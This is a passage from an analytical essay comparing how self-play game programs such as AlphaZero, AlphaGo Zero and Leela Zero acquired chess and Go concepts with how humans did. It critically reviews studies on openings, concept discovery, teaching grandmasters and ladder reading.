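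The burst of basic openings came just as material and mobility were gaining weight in AlphaZero's evaluations. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed these concepts before it could recognise a good opening. They describe "a natural sequence" in which piece values came first, then the burst of openings, then refinement over hundreds of thousands of steps. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because AlphaZero was improving at everything in this period and almost any two abilities would seem to develop together.

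Humans learned chess in a loosely similar order. The Göttingen manuscript contains several openings that are still standard, while the standard piece values came only in the eighteenth century. AlphaZero likewise had standard openings by 60,000 training steps but accurate piece values only at about 128,000. In both cases, a rough sense of material presumably came before either the openings or the accurate values. But if that step always comes first, the other two can come in only two orders, so the sequences would match by chance half the time.

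### From gambits to the hypermoderns

Openings changed along with broader ideas about how to play, and those ideas give a second way to compare AlphaZero with history. Philidor's book of 1749 put pawns at the centre of strategy, but other players mostly misunderstood it for the next 90 years. The Romantic style prevailed from the late eighteenth century until the 1880s. Its players gave up pawns and pieces for a quick attack and cared about winning beautifully. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) point out in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* that declining an offered piece could look ungentlemanly, and that players seldom opened with the queen's pawn. The American master Paul Morphy complained that queen's pawn openings led to dull chess, and he required at least half the games in his matches to begin 1.e4 e5. Such a condition lowers the entropy of first moves even if players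 know just as much about 1.d4.

Wilhelm Steinitz, who became the first official world champion in 1886, rose to prominence by attacking in the Romantic manner, but in 1873 he introduced a new, positional style. He held that good defence can beat off a premature attack from an equal position, so a player should manoeuvre patiently and accumulate small advantages. By the 1927 world championship match, almost every game opened with the Queen's Gambit Declined, which starts from 1.d4. Measured by entropy, the openings in that match would show about as little variety as those played before 1800, although the players understood far more about chess.

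After the First World War, the hypermodern school questioned the rule that a player should occupy the centre with pawns. Aron Nimzowitsch, its leading theorist, showed in *My System* (1925) and other books how pieces could control the centre from a distance. The most recent style imitates computers, with long memorised lines and risky pawn advances. This complicates any comparison with AlphaZero, because chess programs have partly shaped human opening play since the 1990s.

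AlphaZero's training resembles this history most clearly in the contest between attack and defence. In the games Kramnik reviewed, the version trained for 128,000 steps sometimes accepted material that the 64,000-step version sacrificed for an attack, and went on to win. Steinitz answered the Romantics in a similar way. But AlphaZero learned to count material before it began sacrificing it for an attack, and taste strongly influenced the Romantics' sacrifices. Kramnik also learned chess in a tradition where players describe the game's history in these terms, which may have made the pattern easier for him to see.

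The first move shows a fainter resemblance. People played 1.e4 almost exclusively before 1.d4 became slightly more popular in the early twentieth century, and AlphaZero's prior also moved toward 1.d4 late in training. But AlphaZero had adopted both moves during the same burst, so it never went through a long period of playing only 1.e4.

### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's knight attacks a pawn, Black's knight defends it, and White's bishop attacks the defender. Black's two main answers are 3...a6, a pawn move that challenges the bishop, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight. Many players today consider them equally good.

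McGrath and colleagues compared the priors of four fully trained networks that differed in their random seeds.

| Network | Berlin (3...Nf6) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Seed 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Seed 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two networks settled strongly on the Berlin and two on 3...a6. Averaged over the four, the Berlin gets 48.7 percent and 3...a6 gets 45.4 percent, a nearly even split that no single network shows. If we count all other moves as one, the entropy averages 0.63 bits within a network and is 1.30 bits for the four together. About half of the variety comes from differences between runs, which a comparison between one network and a population of human players leaves out.

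The training loop probably explains why each network favors one move so strongly. The search explores a move more when its prior is slightly higher, and the network then learns to raise that prior further. When two moves are nearly equal in strength, a small early accident can decide which one the network comes to prefer. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) found a strong preference for the Berlin in ordinary chess, but self-play does not always lead there, since only two of the four seeds favored it. Four seeds are too few to estimate the odds, because two out of four is compatible with any underlying chance of the Berlin between about 7 and 93 percent.

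People have preferred both moves at different times. Analysts in Berlin studied the defence in the nineteenth century, Johannes Zukertort played it eight times against Steinitz in the championship match of 1886, and Emanuel Lasker, the next champion, used it often. It then fell out of favour because it seemed passive. In 2000 Kramnik played it four times against Garry Kasparov, drew all four games and won the title, and the Berlin became fashionable again. Its place in a historical order therefore depends on whether a historian dates its discovery, in the nineteenth century, or its acceptance, in the early twenty-first.

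One of the runs that chose the Berlin adopted it after around 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training. Peter Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, quotes the researchers' view that this speed is a notable difference from human opening play. It is hard to see how, since training steps can't be converted into years and half of the runs never adopted the Berlin.

Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote both AlphaZero studies, told Doggers that he thinks of the program as a "Petri dish". Researchers can retrain AlphaZero as often as they like, but nobody can restart human history to see whether chess theory would develop the same way again. A stricter test of the claim that AlphaZero departs from human history is therefore whether the human path differs from AlphaZero's training runs by more than those runs differ from each other. The claim fails this test for the Ruy Lopez, because a network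 that prefers 3...a6 is closer to human play of the 1980s than to another network that prefers the Berlin. It passes for first moves, where the three seeds end within 0.26 bits of each other and the human figure is 0.89 bits below the lowest of them, although the mismatches in measurement described above may affect that gap.

### Why people change their openings

Even a complete record of openings wouldn't show exactly what players understood, because people also change what they play for other reasons. Lappo and colleagues tried to separate some of these reasons, using 3.45 million games by strong players from 1971 to 2019. Their baseline assumes pure copying, so if 30 percent of players chose a move in some position one year, about 30 percent should choose it the next. They estimated how far each move's popularity departed from this baseline depending on how common the move already was,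 how well it had scored, and what the top 50 players of that year had done with it.

Black's two main replies to 1.d4 gained players when they were rare and lost them when they were common, by up to 1.9 percentage points a year compared with what copying alone would produce. Win rates had no detectable effect on which reply players chose. The reply 1...d5 became more popular from 1980 to 2005 and then less popular, while 1...Nf6 did the reverse. Players may have favored the less common reply because opponents prepare less for it. Rarity offers no such advantage in AlphaZero's self-play, because the same network plays both sides.

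Other changes do look like learning. In the Caro-Kann defence, players gradually gave up an early pawn exchange that was scoring badly, and computer analysis also rates another move as stronger. In a line of the Sicilian defence, the pawn move h3 spread after elite players succeeded with it, and they may have got the idea from chess programs. Lappo and colleagues also found that the shares of White's first moves have hardly changed since 1971, although opening theory has grown enormously in that time. First moves therefore reveal little about recent progress, and most of the rise in entropy in human play must have come before 1971, when the records are more selective.

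The revival of the Berlin shows that a player's choice of opening can be a poor guide to his judgement of the position. Kramnik thought the resulting endgame was better for White, but not by enough to win. He wanted a way to draw with Black, and the Berlin suited his strategy for that match. Someone who inferred his evaluation from his moves would have wrongly concluded that he thought Black was fine.

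Opening moves also differ from the concepts used for the probes. Those concepts are properties to look for in any position, while 1.e4 is a choice in one position that two players can make for unrelated reasons. McGrath and colleagues are therefore right that AlphaZero did not go through the human sequence of opening moves, but this is only weak evidence of whether it learned the concepts behind the moves in a different order.

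A direct test would compare when each concept emerges in training with when people found it. Dates are available for some concepts. Philidor discussed isolated, doubled and backward pawns in 1749, well before Steinitz taught the accumulation of small advantages, and programmers can define all three weaknesses exactly. Unfortunately, the AlphaZero probes performed worst on concepts involving pawns.

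## Chess concepts AlphaZero found and grandmasters learned

Only concepts that people have found can be placed in the historical order. AlphaZero kept learning after it surpassed the best human players, and whatever it learned then has no human date to compare with, though people might later learn it from the machine. McGrath and colleagues hinted that if a program that never saw a human game contains human concepts, it may also contain new ones that people can understand.

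Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't know and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They write M for what machines know, H for what people know, and M − H for what only machines know. Material and king safety belong to both M and H. Some knowledge belongs only to H, such as how to exploit an opponent who is tired or short of time, which a program that plays itself has no reason to learn. As an example of M − H, they give move 37 by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators. A revised version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in a journal in 2025.

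Schut and colleagues count only new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They exclude the advantage a machine gains simply by calculating more. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that one player can pass on to help another solve a problem. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations, with no name or formula. A position is an example of the concept if its activations satisfy certain inequalities.

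### Two sets of games, one network

To see whether M − H contained anything, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. They put the activations of one layer into a table with a row for each position and computed its rank, the number of independent directions needed to reproduce every row. For example, an activation that always equals the sum of two others adds nothing to the rank.

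| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last of the twenty main layers | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In the last main layer, representing positions from AlphaZero's games takes 412 more directions than representing positions from human games, about 5 percent more. At least 412 directions must therefore lie outside those the human games produce. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. But rank includes every independent variation, useful or not, and a more varied set of positions would also raise it. They reply that the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. This only partly addresses the concern about variety, because later layers respond to combinations of pieces, and two sets of positions can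 have the same input rank even if one contains many more combinations.

Human games are also an incomplete record of what people know about chess, since a grandmaster can understand an idea that never came up in the sampled games. The comparison gave the researchers a reason to search these two layers, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero learned something people don't know.

### From a line of play to a direction

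Schut and colleagues then used AlphaZero's training history to find positions where such knowledge might matter. They compared AlphaZero with an earlier version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61 percent. From AlphaZero's games, they picked the positions where the two versions preferred different moves, because any difference between the versions must come from what AlphaZero learned late in training.

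What AlphaZero learns late can also be a refinement of a concept people already know. Kramnik saw its handling of king safety improve long after the concept could be read from its network, and some of the disagreements between the two versions may come from similar refinements.

For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a line of play that it prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Suppose that after t moves the preferred line gives the activations z⁺ₜ at some layer and a worse line gives z⁻ₜ. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves

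minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line. In words, the position should score higher on v at every step of the good line than at the same step of the bad one. The sum of absolute weights keeps the vector sparse, as the penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes did. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so a working version has to demand some positive gap.)

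Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled positions, because the contrast comes from the lines the search rates better and worse. The researchers added further inequalities for worse lines that branch off a move or two later, and skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equal. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

The method's weakness is that it nearly always finds a vector. In either of the two layers, v has 16,384 adjustable numbers and far fewer inequalities to satisfy, so a suitable vector usually exists even if the good line reflects no idea that applies elsewhere. Separating concepts from accidents therefore depends mostly on the filters.

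### Which candidates survived

A concept should apply to more than one position. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions whose good and bad lines satisfied the same inequalities. They called these positions prototypes, and used some for teaching and the rest for testing.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from its prototypes. The student was an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint, the latest one whose top-ranked move matched the final network's on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. The researchers trained the student to match the final network's policy prior on the teaching positions, without any description of what the positions had in common, and then counted how often the two networks agreed on the unseen ones.

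In the paper's examples, the student was the checkpoint from 16,000 steps. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes raised its agreement to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes were partly just better training material for chess in general.

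This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1 percent of the remainder. It uses the main directions u₁, u₂, … of each set of games, and compares how well k of them can rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min‖v − Σβᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min‖v − Σγᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²,

with the coefficients β and γ chosen to make each error as small as possible. A candidate passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k that the researchers tried. That is not a very demanding test, because each vector came from AlphaZero's own lines of play in the first place, and one would expect AlphaZero's games to rebuild it a little better. A vector can pass even though grandmasters know the idea perfectly well and seldom get to use it.

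Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. The published scores are anonymous. At least one player, Kramnik, had already spent a good deal of time with AlphaZero's games as a co-author of the earlier studies.

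Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, the players chose a move for each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without a verbal explanation or label for the concept. In the third, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

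| Player | Before | After | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

In the first phase, some of the best players in the world agreed with AlphaZero only a quarter of the time, even though they could study the positions at length. Schut and colleagues think people approach a position with fixed expectations about which concepts matter, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

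In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are massed against Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the opposite wing. This plan is slow and eases the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one AlphaZero found that keeps White's advantage.

### A bishop that takes two moves to reach e3

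The difference between a human move and AlphaZero's can look small. In another puzzle, White has a bishop to bring out at move nine. The grandmaster put it on e3, following the usual advice to develop the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5. Black then attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

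In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White lets the queen go and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, plus the pawn from d4. White then carries on developing, with no checkmate or immediate win of material to follow.

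The sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but it loses if the pawn is still on h7. Schut and colleagues attribute this difference to the weakness of Black's king. The king is probably weak because White's capture on g4 has opened a file beside it, the pawn on h6 is too far forward for the king to protect, and the bishop that could have guarded the pawn has just been captured.

Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but provoking this one so that a queen sacrifice will work four moves later is unfamiliar. In another puzzle for the same vector, White plays a quiet queen move to d2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice directly in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They found that the vector was related to the human concepts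 of White's space and recapturing material, which helps explain the connection only a little.

The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The paper presents this as a sign that people can learn the concept, but on its own it is very weak evidence. A player who learned nothing and had a constant one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would score zero and then at least two about 8 percent of the time, so we would expect about one such case by luck among the study's 13 concepts.

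### How far the scores can be trusted

The total is better evidence. If all the puzzles were independent, the gain of 22 percentage points would have a standard error of about 9, and a change that large in either direction would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Much of the gain comes from the first player, who started at zero and whose score could not fall. Without that player, the gain is 16 points with a standard error of 11.

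Schut and colleagues also reported an average over concepts: players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the result seven standard errors above zero. That standard error can't be right. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and the changes add up to 11 puzzles. The least spread-out whole-number changes that fit these results give a standard error of 0.32, so the mean is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 percent of the time.

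So the players probably did improve, but the design can't show what they learned. By the third phase, they had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers and knew that the obvious move was often wrong. That lesson alone would make them look harder at strange moves and score better, even if they hadn't learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves routinely. A control group would be more convincing. Its players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test, like the student networks given random positions.

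*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, that the grandmasters may already have known the concepts and missed the moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation, since a player could easily think of provoking the pawn to h6 but reject it as pointless because they didn't see the queen sacrifice at the end of the line. If so, the gap in that puzzle is largely one of calculation, which Schut and colleagues meant to exclude.

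Better calculation doesn't explain the players' improvement, however, since nobody gets much better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions. They may have learned where calculation was worth the effort. That is useful, and chess teachers pass on a good deal of such knowledge, but it is harder to call it a concept that people lacked.

### What the teaching filter leaves out

Even if the grandmasters learned everything they seemed to, the study could not show that people can learn most of what a superhuman system has learned. Before showing any concepts to people, the researchers discarded the candidates they couldn't teach to a network, which left 2 percent. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts drawn from that 2 percent.

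*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a machine concept alien if it is effectively impossible to translate into human terms, and conjectures that neural networks depend on few such concepts or none. If AlphaZero does have alien concepts, a teaching filter is likely to remove many of them, and the grandmasters' scores would not show whether there were none or thousands.

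The rejected vectors also don't show that 98 percent of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. Many of them probably captured chance features of a single position, as the method's vectors often do, and others may have encoded familiar ideas. The method considers only sparse directions, so the count may leave out concepts that the network stores in other forms.

A network is also not a very good substitute for a human pupil. The student is an early version of its teacher, so the two share a design and early training, and it learns by adjusting its weights directly. It may easily learn something a grandmaster never could, while a grandmaster might grasp from two examples an idea that the student misses. To find out how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could acquire, researchers would have to show players a random sample of the positions where AlphaZero outplays them, including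 those that no known concept covers, and measure how much of the difference in play disappears.

### Later attempts to pass on what engines know

No one appears to have repeated the grandmaster study. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are private, though an outside group could apply the method to the open-source Leela. Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut and colleagues used only positions from standard chess, so it would be worth testing variants too. The transformer that Lomasov's group studied plays at about 2,750 Elo in standard chess but drops toward amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Some concepts that look general in a chess network may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

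Newer work has focused on putting an engine's ideas into words, which the grandmasters didn't have. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had language models describe Stockfish's plans in 100 puzzles, then tested whether each description helped a player find good moves, including against awkward replies. The players in the main tests were also language models. Descriptions based on Stockfish's lines helped, though usually less than the lines themselves. A list of the concepts in the puzzle, such as "fork" or "king safety", typically made little difference. If people are similar, the grandmasters may have learned more from AlphaZero's concrete lines than they would have from names for the concepts.

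Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for ideas in a form that anyone can check. A language model proposes rules about positions as short programs, and their method keeps the rules that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a good move, the method selects the rules that best separate positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one. The rules are finally tested on eight new positions of each type, and on eight more where play began with the good move but then went wrong. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

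The best model, Fable 5, scored 0.03 when asked directly for explanations and 0.30 with this method. That is a large improvement, but a rule that guessed by coin toss would average about 0.35, so many of the chosen rules must have failed badly on at least one group. Fifteen titled players preferred the method's explanations in 60 percent of 232 comparisons, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9. These comparisons did not test whether reading the explanations improved their play.

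Been Kim, the last-named author of the AlphaZero study, has since proposed a more active kind of teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model should work out what its user understands and explain its own concepts in conversation. The AlphaZero study had ended by suggesting a more limited form of interaction, in which players could try their own moves and see the program's replies. With that tool, a grandmaster who preferred the bishop on e3 could have tested the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn on h7 and seen that it fails.

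## Go: corner sequences, ladders and encircled groups

Four chess grandmasters seem to have picked up a few ideas from AlphaZero. Professional Go players as a group have studied machines since 2016 and changed how they play. The ladder in Go is the clearest example of a concept that beginners learn almost at once but self-taught programs learn late. Superhuman programs still misjudge encircled groups, which amateurs understand easily.

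In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. When both players pass, each scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus (usually 7.5 points) for moving second. A group that encloses two separate empty intersections, or "eyes", can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players use the term "life and death" for the problem of which groups can survive.

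### Three days from random play

DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017, shortly before AlphaZero, and it learned Go by the same kind of self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training run of about three days, with 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps.

| Hours of training | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
| 3 | Captures stones greedily, much like a human beginner |
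| 10 | Prefers a weak corner move |
| 19 | Shows the basics of life and death, territory (surrounded area) and influence (stones that will help in later fights) |
| 36 | Is stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 47 | Plays the "3-3 invasion" more often than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | Balances several battles in a game that ends with a half-point win |
| 72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 |

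The program starts by grabbing stones before it has learned anything else, much like a human beginner. AlphaZero similarly relied on material early in its chess training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the training run as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

That description fits what AlphaGo Zero had learned by the end better than the order in which it learned it. The entries for 3, 19 and 70 hours each describe a single game in the researchers' words, without any measurement. Understanding life and death also requires understanding capture, so those two could hardly have come in the other order. Silver and colleagues list the endgame, capturing races and the initiative among the other human concepts the program discovered, but they don't say when each one appeared.

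### Corner sequences and the 3-3 invasion

Go games usually begin in the corners, where the edges of the board make territory easier to surround. Over the centuries, players have worked out standard exchanges there, called joseki, that leave both sides reasonably satisfied. Silver and colleagues picked five joseki that are common in professional play and recorded when each first occurred in AlphaGo Zero's games, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same. The five were the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the attach and draw back, the 5-3 point press and a pincer involving the 3-3 point.

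Counting a sequence as learned when it first appears sets a very low threshold. The five sequences were rare throughout training. The scales on their frequency charts go no higher than 0.4 percent, and one stops at 0.0025 percent. The order of first appearances also partly reflects length, because the sequences range from six to twelve moves and longer ones will tend to appear later even if they are no harder to understand. A half-trained network that chose the standard move 30 percent of the time at every step would complete a six-move sequence about once in 1,400 attempts and a twelve-move sequence about once in 1.9 million.

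Silver and colleagues don't say when people first played the five sequences, so this timeline can't be compared with the historical order. The 3-3 invasion does allow a rough comparison. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can then play underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner, while the first player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. People knew this invasion long before AlphaGo, but teachers advised against playing it early because they thought the wall was worth more than the corner.

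AlphaGo Zero favoured the 3-3 invasion after 47 hours of training, 11 hours after it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, and later favoured a new variation. In *AlphaGo joseki (Zero and Master)*, a discussion among Go players, one contributor cites "don't invade 3-3 early" as advice that AlphaGo overturned. Another explains that in the traditional line, one side approaches the corner, the other attacks the approaching stone from the far side, and the invasion follows, ending with a solid connection. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that started from human games, rates that connection as a mistake and favours a push along the second line, which makes the result better for the other player.

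The same contributor noticed that AlphaGo Zero's preferred pattern in the corner is identical to Master's, apart from two stones outside it. Master began with human games and AlphaGo Zero with random moves, so this is some evidence that programs with different starting points can reach the same joseki. The evidence would be stronger if the two programs did not share a network design and a search method.

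Human players learned the early corner invasion from AI, so the date they adopted it can't count as independent evidence that humans and AI learn Go concepts in the same order. A fair comparison has to use human games from before 2016.

### What changed in human play

Facebook AI Research (2019) measured the change by comparing the moves in 87,000 professional games played between 1700 and 2018 with the choices of ELF OpenGo, its open-source version of AlphaZero for Go. Agreement rose over the centuries and then jumped in 2016, the year Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. The company took this as a sign that AI had improved professional play, but conceded that the correlation wasn't conclusive. The date is a little early for that explanation, because players couldn't consult a program of professional strength at home until open-source ones arrived in 2017 and 2018.

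Players can also match a program's moves without understanding them. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum discussion, one player points out that someone who memorises an AI opening won't necessarily play any better once the memorised part ends. Another notes that a large dip in the historical curve, which Facebook's notes blamed on the Second World War, coincided with the "New Fuseki" era, when leading players were trying radically different openings. So the curve reflects fashions in opening play as well as strength. ELF also applied the modern 7.5-point bonus for White to games played under other rules.

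*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how tense a position is by making small changes to it and recording how much they alter a forecast of who will own each point. The forecast comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. A position is tense if small changes alter the forecast a great deal. The measure doesn't depend on whether a player chose the program's move. It hardly changed when the researchers varied the depth of KataGo's search tenfold, which makes it reliable in one sense, but it still relies on KataGo's evaluation of the board.

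### Stronger, but no better at predicting people

To see what human examples would add, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games. They then tested both networks on professional games.

| Network | Correct predictions of professional moves |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% |

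The human-trained network predicted people's moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of self-play training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with a squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. (The paper's text gives the opposite result, but its table is clear.)

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared their program's choices during training with moves from 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015, before AlphaGo could have influenced them. Agreement reached about 46 percent after 125,000 training steps and then levelled off, although training continued to 1.5 million steps and the program kept getting stronger. A stronger program can still be closer to human play, since the larger AlphaGo Zero was both stronger and slightly better at predicting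 professionals' moves.

Tian and colleagues also expected the program's knowledge to spread from the endgame toward the opening, because at first only the last few moves have a clear connection to the score. Moves 1 to 60 did lag behind, but the program learned moves 61 to 120 and moves 121 to 180 at almost the same rate. The researchers call the trend weak and attribute the lag in the opening to some early overfitting. The company's announcement described ELF OpenGo as learning "in the opposite direction of human players", which is a stronger claim than the curves support.

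### A ladder, move by move

A ladder is a way of capturing a group by repeatedly leaving it only one liberty as it tries to run. Go players label the columns with letters from the left, skipping I, and the rows with numbers from the bottom. Suppose White has a stone on D4, Black has stones on C4, C5 and D3, and it is Black's turn.

| Black plays | White's only escape | White's liberties after escaping |
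|---|---|---|
| E4 | D5 | D6 and E5 |
| D6 | E5 | E6 and F5 |
| F5 | E6 | E7 and F6 |
| E7 | F6 | F7 and G6 |

Each time White extends, the group has two liberties, and Black must fill the correct one. If Black answered D5 with E5 instead of D6, White would extend to D6, gain three liberties and escape. With correct play, the stones zigzag diagonally across the board until White runs out of space in the top right corner. Black's 30th move then captures 30 stones.

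If White already has a stone on Q16, near the opposite corner, White's 23rd escaping move, at P16, connects to it and gains liberties, so the group escapes. Black is left with a broken line of stones that White can attack from many sides. The Q16 stone is called a ladder breaker. Before playing E4, Black needs to know whether it is there, twelve columns and twelve rows away from the stone under attack.

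Beginners meet ladders in their first lessons. They learn that the pattern repeats, so they can follow the diagonal with a finger instead of reading out 46 moves. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only "much later in training", though they don't say how many hours in. Nobody knows when people first discovered ladders, so we can say only that AlphaGo Zero's order differs from the order in which beginners learn, not that it differs from the order of discovery.

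Tian and colleagues made the comparison more exact. They took the decisive position from each of 100 games with ladders, collected from an online server for Go programs, and counted how often ELF OpenGo made a ladder mistake at different stages of training. The error rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) stayed constant, rose when the researchers lowered that rate, and then fell again. Mistakes continued late into training. Searching 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600 reduced them but did not eliminate them.

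With a curve like that, no single checkpoint marks when the program learned ladders. The study also didn't test human beginners on the same 100 positions, and a beginner who understands ladders can still overlook a breaker on the far side of the board. The test does show that ELF OpenGo remained unreliable at ladders, which people consider elementary, even at the level of play where its earlier prototype had beaten four top professionals 20 games to 0.

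### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

*Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (Du, 2023) looked for the computation that Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, uses to read ladders. The test used 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 percent when there was no breaker and 3.4 percent when there was one.

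Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the network's calculation for the boards without one. Leela Zero has 40 blocks of layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Copying a single channel in the first five blocks accounted for about 80 percent of the difference between the two cases. The next most important channel accounted for 16 percent.

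The network therefore does not play the ladder out internally. Information can travel at most two points per block, and the network judges the ladder almost as soon as information about the breaker can arrive. Some other channels seemed to trace the ladder's path, but copying their activations did not change the move, so relying on what was readable in the activations would have been misleading.

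The important channel doesn't represent a ladder, either. When Du moved one stone to eliminate the ladder, the channel hardly changed, although the network's choice of move changed completely. The channel seems to register whether something stands along a diagonal, and other parts of the network determine whether that matters. Leela Zero also has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, whereas a person who understands one direction understands them all.

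### Why ladders come late

One possible explanation is the network's design. AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are all convolutional networks, which combine information from small filters that each cover a three-by-three area of the board. Tian and colleagues suspect that such networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases instead. Facebook AI Research adds that learning each additional ladder length probably takes extra training.

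Small filters can't make ladders impossible to learn. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has 39 filter layers in its main part, and each passes information one point further in every direction, so twelve layers are enough to connect D4 with Q16. The filters could still delay learning, since many layers have to work together before any of them helps with ladders. Leela Zero is some evidence against pure memorisation, because one of its channels handled breakers for ladders with different starting points and lengths. But Du studied a fully trained network and simple breakers, and ELF OpenGo may have done something cruder. Nobody seems to have measured when a self-taught transformer learns ladders, which would directly test whether small filters cause the delay.

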